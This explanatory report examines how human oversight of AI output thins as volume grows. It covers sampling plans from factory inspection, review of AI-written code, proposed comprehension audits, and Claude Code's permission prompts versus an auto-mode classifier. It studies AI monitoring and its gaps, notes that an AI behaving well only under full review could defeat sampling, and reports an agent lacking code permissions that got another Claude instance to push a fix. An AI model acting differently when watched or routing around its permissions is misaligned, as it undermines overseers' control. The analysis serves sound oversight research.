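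She could have clerks check a random sample of 200 drafts a month and restore full review whenever they found three or more mistakes. They would find that many in only about one month in 44 at an error rate of 0.5%, but in 94% of months at 5%.

Each review in the sample costs $10 and saves $6, so the sample loses $800 a month. False alarms add about $900 a month to that loss on average, because a month of needless full review loses $40,000. Even if the warning saved only one month of losses, the sample would pay for itself as long as such a jump happened more often than about once every 23 years.

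Sampling also checks software that chooses which cases people see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 25.

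If the error rate never changed, none of this would be worth paying for once the insurer knew the rate. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a survey of factory inspection methods, reports that when a process has a constant defect rate and costs grow in proportion to the number of items, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything if the defect rate is above a "break-even quality" and nothing if it is below. For the insurer's average draft, with $2,000 at stake, the break-even error rate is 0.83%. Sampling can be the best policy only when quality varies around the break-even level.

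The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* behaved much like this. Almost every review checked every line or none, and reviewers switched between the two near the 4.5% error rate, where a full check saved as much time as it took. At a stated rate of 5%, checking everything took 27 minutes, checking nothing had an expected loss of 30 minutes, and 54% of the reviews checked every line. Partial checks had some value in this task, though, so checking all or nothing was not the best policy for a single document.

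### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Since at least the 1940s, factories have had written rules for inspecting less after good results. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, quotes Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control. In 1942 he described varying inspection "in direct relation to the importance of the characteristics inspected" and in inverse relation to the quality found. Importance and quality correspond roughly to L and e in the insurer's rule.

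Dodge's plan for continuous production, published in 1943 and now called CSP-1, has two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias. On finding a defective one, go back to step 1.

Inspectors repair or replace the defective items they find. Hryniewicz gives the formulas, which assume that every item has the same chance e of being defective, independently of the others. On average, the two steps last this many items:

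full inspection: u = (1 − (1 − e)^i) / (e(1 − e)^i)

sampling: v = 1 / (f·e)

The share inspected is (u + f·v) / (u + v), which simplifies to

s = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − e)^i)

If inspectors notice every defect they examine, a fraction e(1 − s) of all items are defective and escape.

Suppose the insurer adopts the plan with i = 100 and f = 1/10. At an error rate of 0.5%, a spell of full reading lasts about 130 drafts and a spell of sampling about 2,000, of which clerks read 200. They read 330 of every 2,130 drafts, or 15.5%, and 42 of the 50 mistakes a month escape.

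At an error rate of 5%, a run of 100 drafts is entirely correct only 0.6% of the time, so a spell of full reading lasts about 3,360 drafts. Sampling lasts only about 200 drafts before a clerk finds a mistake. Clerks therefore read about 95% of all drafts, and 25 in 10,000 go out with mistakes. That is fewer than when the AI made a tenth as many mistakes, because the plan returns clerks to full reading when they find one.

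The most errors escape at an intermediate error rate of about 2%, when clerks read just under half of the drafts and about 1.1% of all drafts are wrong and escape. The plan's main attraction is that this share is no higher at any other steady error rate.

The ceiling assumes that inspectors catch every error in what they check. If the clerks catch only a fraction c of those errors, they return to full reading only after the ones they notice, so e × c replaces e in the formula for s. The rate of escaped errors becomes e(1 − s × c).

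| Error rate | Catch rate | Share of drafts read | Escaped errors per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 15% | 42 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 13% | 46 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 11% | 48 |
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 25 |
| 5% | 60% | 70% | 290 |
| 5% | 30% | 33% | 450 |

While the AI makes few mistakes, careless reading does little harm, so people have little reason to notice it. When the error rate jumps to 5%, clerks who notice 30% of mistakes have a 22% chance of finding none in 100 drafts in a row. They soon return to sampling and read a third of the drafts, and 4.5% of all drafts go out with errors. Even if they read every draft, 3.5% would. The plan no longer limits the share of drafts that go out with errors, because at least 70% of the AI's mistakes escape however many it makes. An insurer that wants the plan's protection therefore has to measure c, the share of mistakes its clerks notice, separately,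 for example with seeded errors.

The plan also weakens if the error rate changes at the wrong moments. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that it still guarantees a limit when quality is unstable, but for the insurer's version that limit rises from 1.1% to 8.2%. In the worst case, the clerks get 100 good drafts while they read everything and only bad ones once they start to sample. On average nine bad drafts go out before a clerk opens one, so nine in every 110 drafts are bad and go out unread. Hryniewicz cites a description of this case as an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. An AI that behaved well only under full review would come close to it.

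### Switching rules in MIL-STD-105 and ISO 2859

Many buyers receive goods in batches, called lots, and inspect a random sample of each lot to decide whether to accept all of it. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), an edition of MIL-STD-105, set rules for when inspectors should change how strictly they judged a supplier.

| Change | Condition |
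|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Inspectors reject 2 of 5 consecutive lots |
| Tightened to normal | They accept 5 lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | They accept at least 10 lots in a row with few defects in the samples, production is steady, and the authority in charge agrees |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one lot, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |
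| Stop accepting by sample | 10 lots in a row stay on tightened inspection |

A supplier needs ten good lots to earn lighter inspection, and even then someone in authority has to want the change, but one bad lot can end the lighter inspection. When the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) revised these rules, it kept that asymmetry. It also required inspectors to stop sampling after rejecting five lots under tightened inspection, until the supplier corrected the problem.

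The international standard ISO 2859-1 uses similar rules. ISO (1999) presents tightened inspection as protection for the consumer and reduced inspection as an incentive that the authority in charge may offer. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden (2026) writes that a new edition adds skip-lot inspection to the switching rules as a further step. He reported in April that the final draft had been approved but that editing errors were delaying publication.

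### What carries over to AI output

ISO 2859-1 and MIL-STD-105 both list data, records and administrative procedures as things they can cover, so they could plausibly be applied to claim decisions. Their most useful feature for the insurer is that they state in advance what will bring inspection back, and a planned reduction in checking needs the same kind of rule.

The US military's later standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, requires inspectors to resume full inspection after any defect, after a stoppage of more than three operating days, or when the units' configuration changes or production conditions become unstable. For the insurer, a new model version would be a change of configuration. One hundred clean drafts would be too few to end full review of the new model. If clerks notice 60% of errors, the manager needs about 600 to be 95% confident that its error rate is below the break-even 0.83%.

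*MIL-STD-1916* also requires enough staff at or near the inspection station to resume full inspection. At an error rate of 0.5%, Dodge's plan takes the insurer about 100 hours a month, which one clerk can manage. At 5% it takes over 630 hours, nearly full-time work for four clerks. An insurer that keeps only one clerk to save money can't follow its own rule if the error rate rises that far.

Rules based on severity are harder to transfer to AI output. The Department of Defense sorted defects into critical, major and minor, tightened or relaxed inspection separately for each class, and let the authority in charge require inspection of every unit for critical defects. The insurer could likewise keep separate counts for overpaid check-ups and refused emergencies. But a part's defects usually have predictable effects, whereas the same misread date could cost one claimant $20 and delay another's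 surgery. The 1989 standard also describes its plans as unsuitable for acceptable defect rates below 0.01%, and some of the most harmful errors may fall in that range.

A factory inspector can measure a bolt against a gauge, but two clerks may disagree about whether a policy covers a knee brace. At the usual error rate, logging one error under Dodge's plan commits the team to reading about 130 more drafts, which takes nearly nine hours, so a clerk in doubt has a reason to call the draft correct. Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, later softened the rule so that inspectors return to full inspection only if they find a second defect soon after the first. That would reduce the pressure on the clerk, but the team would respond more slowly when the AI really has got worse.

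AI errors can also be discovered long after the decision. If inspectors find a critical defect while sampling, *MIL-STD-1916* has them inspect everything made since the last good unit. By the time an appeal reveals a faulty refusal six months later, the insurer may have sent out 60,000 decisions. A sampled draft that looked right the day before the discovery doesn't show that the fault is recent. Clerks can search the old files and pay the claims, but some claimants will already have gone without treatment.

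## Human review of AI-written code

The insurer would struggle to find out whether its clerks read drafts less carefully than they did a year ago. A software company already has much of this evidence about its own reviewers, because the system that stores its code also logs who reviewed each change, what they wrote and when they approved it. Researchers have used these logs to track human review as AI took over much of the coding.

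A pull request shows a developer's colleagues which lines a change would add or remove. One of them reads the change, comments on any lines that look wrong, and either approves it or asks for a new version. After approval, the developer can merge the change into the shared code.

Reviewers look for bugs, but review also spreads knowledge of the code, so that somebody else knows how it works if it breaks while the author is away. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and other research linking participation in review to fewer defects after release. Understanding matters more when an AI system writes the code, because the developer who submits it may not have read it closely. If the reviewer also skims it, there may be nobody who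 understands it.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company shared its data anonymously and took no part in the analysis.

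Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | By April 2026 |
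|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to receive, it now received about 310, so the number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

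The extra reviews were mostly approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This is consistent with people having a fixed amount of time for careful review and dealing with the rest as quickly as they can.

Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review. Changes that still got a human review with comments remained slow. In 2026 the slowest tenth took at least about 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from 63 hours before volume grew. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by letting more changes bypass substantive human review rather than by having its reviewers work faster.

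Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, AI-labelled changes were as likely as other changes to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. So human review at this company seems to have declined for all code. The comparison is weakest at the end of the period, when only about a tenth of pull requests lacked the label. The AI-labelled changes may also have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture.

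It is harder to say whether the code got worse. He and colleagues call the merge rate stable, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. They put more weight on what happened after merging. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-authored change than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Developers seem to have been busier in general, with no special need to repair AI code.

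He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out slower damage. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, so these measures miss undiscovered bugs. Reverts can also become a smaller share of all pull requests because the total is growing. The company also had favourable conditions for using AI, with many new projects and no limits on spending for the tools.

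The comments don't show whether human review loosened, either. Reviewers may have commented on a smaller share of changes because the code had fewer faults or because an automated reviewer had already reported them.

### Learned trust, workload and habit

The log of a single company can't show why people review less as they gain experience with AI. Yu and colleagues tried to find out from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had 11,429 reviews from seven months, in which their 400 reviewers approved more of AI agents' changes and commented less as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

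- Learned trust: reviewers find that the agents' code is usually sound and reasonably ask less of it.
- Workload: the queue grows, and reviewers clear it by approving more.
- Habit: after many uneventful approvals, reviewers approve almost automatically.

Yu and colleagues favour habit, probably made worse by workload, as the explanation for rising approval rates. They argue that reviewers acting on learned trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as thoroughly. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady commented about as much as before.

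This evidence isn't enough to support that conclusion. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem. If the agents made fewer mistakes, reviewers who read every line would approve more and comment less, and the same people would tend to do both. Learned trust can also justify inspecting less, as Moray and Inagaki argued about people who monitor reliable machines.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests longer queues. But approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so a backlog could explain looser review of AI code only if it made reviewers more lenient towards AI alone. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, so smaller changes do not explain the looser review.

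Yu and colleagues also looked at people who had reviewed several agents. Approval rose by 9.4 points for OpenAI's Codex, 9.8 for GitHub's Copilot and 8.7 for Cognition's Devin. Three products are unlikely to improve by such similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers changed. But this evidence comes from only a few dozen pairings of a reviewer with an agent, and approval fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, though the data for it were even more limited.

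The explanations make different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

| Explanation | If the queue shrinks | If the agent's code gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | Little changes | Reviewers find more faults and become stricter |
| Workload | Reviewers comment more again | Reviewers become stricter only if they have time |
| Habit | Little changes | Reviewers stay lenient until a failure alarms them |

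Researchers could test the effect of the review queue with the logs they already have, by comparing the same person's reviews in busy and quiet weeks. To see how reviewers respond to worse code, they would need to know which changes were faulty, so a project would have to agree to let them plant errors. If experienced reviewers caught fewer of these errors than new reviewers did, even in quiet weeks, workload could not be the whole explanation.

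The two sets of data may have different causes. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers left comments in the same number of reviews while their load doubled, and they were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others, which fits workload as the cause. In the open-source projects, reviewers became more lenient towards AI while becoming stricter with people, which fits learned trust or habit better.

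Learned trust is more plausible if agents' code is as good as people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones, or less likely, to have introduced bugs, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But projects mainly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and every change in the comparison had already passed whatever review its project required. Such comparisons also generally count only bugs that somebody has found.

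Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that the share of agents' changes that projects merged stayed fairly stable as the projects continued using the agents. If reviewers were steadily letting more through, one might expect that share to rise. But Yu and colleagues counted approvals per review, and a change can get several reviews before anyone decides whether to merge it.

### Changes that only their author reads

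Some code gets no review from a second person. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) combined the collection of AI agents' pull requests that Yu and colleagues used with human-written ones from the same projects and months. They then counted the pull requests that had no review or comment from anyone except automated tools and the person or account that opened them.

| Who opened the pull request | Merged changes | No outside human review or comment |
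|---|---|---|
| A person working without an AI agent | 140,042 | 19.8% |
| A person working with an AI agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| An AI agent, from its own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |

The gap between 79.0% and 1.7% is probably due partly to how Gao and colleagues counted. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads and comments on the result counts as an outside reviewer if the agent opened the pull request, but the same reading isn't counted if the developer opened it. Some of the 79.0% may therefore have had one careful human reader. When a colleague reviews a human-written change, both the author and the reviewer know the code.

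Contributors who had written none of a project's existing code got the least scrutiny when they used AI. Of their merged changes, 87% had no outside review or comment, compared with 23% for such contributors working without AI. Projects would normally want to check newcomers more closely. But newcomers to a popular project usually can't merge their own work, so some of these contributors were probably insiders. Gao and colleagues measured who had written the code just before each project's first AI-assisted change, so anyone who joined later counts as a newcomer. They also did not link multiple accounts belonging to the same person.

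They also did not control for the type of task, and suspect that people mostly used AI for easy fixes. Skipping review of a spelling correction does little harm. A project could decide in advance which changes are safe to merge without review, but few seem to have done so. Of 145 projects whose documents Gao and colleagues examined, only 19 had any guidance on using AI agents.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI, such as a coding tool's signature. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace.

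People in these projects reviewed about 80% of merged changes without traces of AI in both periods. For changes with such traces, the rate was typically eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors, so it seems to come from some projects that merge a great many changes. Among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, the share of changes reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30%.

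In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without traces of AI and 36% for changes with them. Bodkin and colleagues take the drop as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Growth in the amount of code could produce much the same figures. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the spring of 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.8 times as many lines, comments per line would fall to about 36% of the earlier rate with no change in effort. The line counts also include files that programs generate, which people rarely read. Most likely, as at the company with the doubling target, reviewers did about as much careful review as before while the amount of code grew, so each new line got less attention whether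 or not it needed careful review.

### Review inside the AI companies

Companies that build AI models also use them to write their own software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

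Anthropic has responded by having Claude also review code, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. To test this, Anthropic examined past incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai, and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The company points out that its own excellent engineers had missed those bugs.

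This is decent evidence for adding an automated reviewer, but little evidence for removing human ones. Every bug in the test had caused an incident, so it had already got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. The test therefore left out the bugs that people caught in review, and nobody knows how many of those the automated reviewer would have missed.

Anthropic has nevertheless reduced human review. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes that an internal version of a tool called Claude Tag merges more than half of the company's code. Several automated reviewers, each with a narrow task, examine each change, and the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Clinton says that engineers own final approval, but this can't mean that a person reads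 every change.

In one earlier case, the company reduced checking because Claude had a good record. Its security staff used to assess the design of each new project. They built a tool that had Claude do the assessment, and once they were confident that it judged risk accurately, they let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk as low. Clinton does not say how they measured its accuracy. He says the review matters less now because developers can build a prototype in hours, so a design flaw no longer wastes months of work.

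Several of Anthropic's safeguards resemble those that a planned reduction in human review needs. The company sorts its code by risk and keeps strict human approval for some of it. A new AI reviewer can at first only suggest comments for a person to approve. Staff try to slip malicious changes past the automated reviewers, and people check a sample of the automatic approvals, with more from the riskier code. But Clinton doesn't publish the size of that sample or the share of planted changes the automated reviewers catch, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works. Staff could also plant faults among the sampled approvals to measure how well people catch them. The value of the whole arrangement also depends partly on whether AI reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes that AI authors make.

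Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that diagnosed failures but had no permission to change code. After an upgrade to its model, the agent messaged another instance of Claude that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Human review stopped the change. Reviewers would have had little warning of this behavior from the agent's record before the upgrade.

Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company, which says it approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. It released changes twice as often while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a more direct measure of harm than a count of reverts. But Intercom reported these figures itself, and many other things may have improved at the same time.

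Some people at these companies say they no longer know their code well. Anthropic quotes an employee who, on days when everything breaks, realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in a personal statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", said staff have little choice but to have one instance of the company's Astra model read what another has produced. He added that one or one and a half model generations earlier, people were still reading the code.

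These accounts come from a few individuals, one of whom was writing to warn people, so they can't show how common the practice is. They do fit how the companies describe their own work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. The definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

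### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors working inside an AI company choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and study it. They then call the people responsible, on short notice, to a meeting of about ninety minutes. The team has to explain, without help from AI, how the work is designed, what the code does, why they made their choices and what they found. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't.

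The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company has to pause releases of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

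An invented example shows what the auditors would look for. AI agents have written about 70% of a program that runs training experiments and automatically passes the best result to other teams. The team's lead explains the design well and says the program leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although every pull request had a recorded review and the usual measures looked good.

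In the second example, an engineer passes a comprehension audit even though they can't explain why a test result jumped and had ignored the jump for an unsound reason. They pass because they know what they did and can discuss its weaknesses. The audit therefore tests whether anybody understands the work, which is one purpose of code review. It is not designed to measure how many bugs get through.

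Auditors could check only a small sample. If 10% of a company's projects would fail, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one of them. That assumes the auditors recognize every team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognized only 60% of such teams, the chance would fall to 74%. If all 22 teams passed, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 13% of its projects would fail, even if the auditors missed nothing.

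No company has tried the idea. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours in all (about 45 per audit). The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in the meetings. Neither figure includes training the auditors or giving them access to the company's systems. Auditors would also need enough expertise to question specialists, and few independent organizations have it. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company pays them or can withdraw their access.

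The estimate leaves out the time developers would spend reading code, which may be the largest cost. Bodkin and colleagues expect people who might face an audit to try harder to understand their work, and for developers that would mean reading much more of the code that AI writes for them. At a company where each engineer merges eight times as much code as two years earlier, that reading could use up a good part of the time that AI saved.

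## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent can do damage that never shows up in the code it writes. Suppose an engineer at the insurer asks an agent to clear old test claims out of a database. Partway through, the agent asks her to approve a command that would delete every claim from before 2024, including real ones. If she approves it, the claims disappear at once, and a colleague who later reads the finished code will find nothing wrong with it.

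Developers call this pause a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, required approval by default for every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Nominally, users review 100% of these actions, so safety depends on the catch rate.

Approval prompts give people little information about the command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in working products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of trouble in that study. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the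 prompt gave them too little information; a few reports involved both.

People also get tired of answering approval prompts. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people keep approving actions but stop paying close attention to them.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

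Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the work that follows one instruction).

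Anthropic interprets the change in behavior after enough commands have gone well as a change in the form of oversight, though it could also mean that people abandon oversight. In Anthropic's interpretation, new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users.

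Other data also suggest that people still direct the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions. At that rate, an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions.

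Developers seem to interrupt agents mostly to avoid wasted work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In the survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well against a misunderstanding, which takes minutes to cause harm, but badly against a deletion, which may finish before anyone reads the command.

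Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give up approval prompts compensate with other protections, such as restricting which files the agent can reach. Respondents who granted more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards, and they approved actions without close review more often. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

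Some of the decline in attention is probably sensible. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the requests that most deserve limited attention. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice or admit how little they read.

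The usage study followed only accounts opened after September 2025, so a person needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 sessions, and people who use a tool that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they never liked. On balance, experienced users seem to keep supervising the direction of the work while checking fewer individual commands.

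### Replacing approval with an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped relying on approval prompts for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where a second AI model judges the agent's actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode checks an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because neither does much lasting harm. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one blocked.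 If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The company justified the change partly with usage data. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

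Attentive people also approve harmless commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The figure for plans shows that people object to some things, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as a design they dislike. Approving a plan also determines little about which commands the agent will run. In one incident from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies.

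The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that measured the catch rate directly, with seeded errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, and the testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. They refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The figures that Anthropic published imply this breakdown:

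| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it is unclear from the published account whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been hasty from the start.

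The table also shows that these testers would add little as a second check. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have refused about 16 if people and the classifier missed commands independently. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

### What the experiment compared

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without stopping, which is a reason to examine the design closely. But a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be the result of favourable rounding. The question is how far the result applies outside the test.

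The testers were paid to finish an exercise, so they had less reason to read each command than a developer who might lose a week of her own work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The dangerous commands were also clear-cut, while an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted.

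The classifier does somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what she meant, so it is still worth interrupting her to ask. Employees had themselves refused some of the 52 actions.

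Interpreting a catch rate also requires a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Anthropic does not give a false-alarm rate for the experiment.

Most importantly, the experiment compared the classifier with people answering a stream of mostly harmless prompts. It didn't test better-designed human review, in which an engineer might see three prompts a day, each stating the consequences, such as "this deletes 41,000 claims and there is no backup". The company can reasonably conclude that its classifier beats the review its customers were actually doing, but not that it beats the best review they could do.

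*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the nearest independent comparison. It studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The prompts described every action in plain language.

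- People who approved each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- In another group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. These people blocked 53.9%.
- People who set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") blocked about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask" and then said yes.

The 59.6% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two measure different things. More than a third of the simulated assistant's actions went too far, so people had plenty of practice refusing, and the session was too short to tire anyone. Some approvals also weren't mistakes, since a person may decide on the spot that she wants the lounge pass. Yan still gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough to restore attention. The model removed eight harmless prompts and flagged every action that mattered, yet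 people approved nearly half of the flagged actions.

Anthropic's other comparison used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't account for how often the systems flagged each kind of session. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those working on live systems may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

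The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, instead of relying on the classifier alone. That advice depends on people reading more carefully when more is at stake. Most of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues said they do. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

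### What an independent test would need

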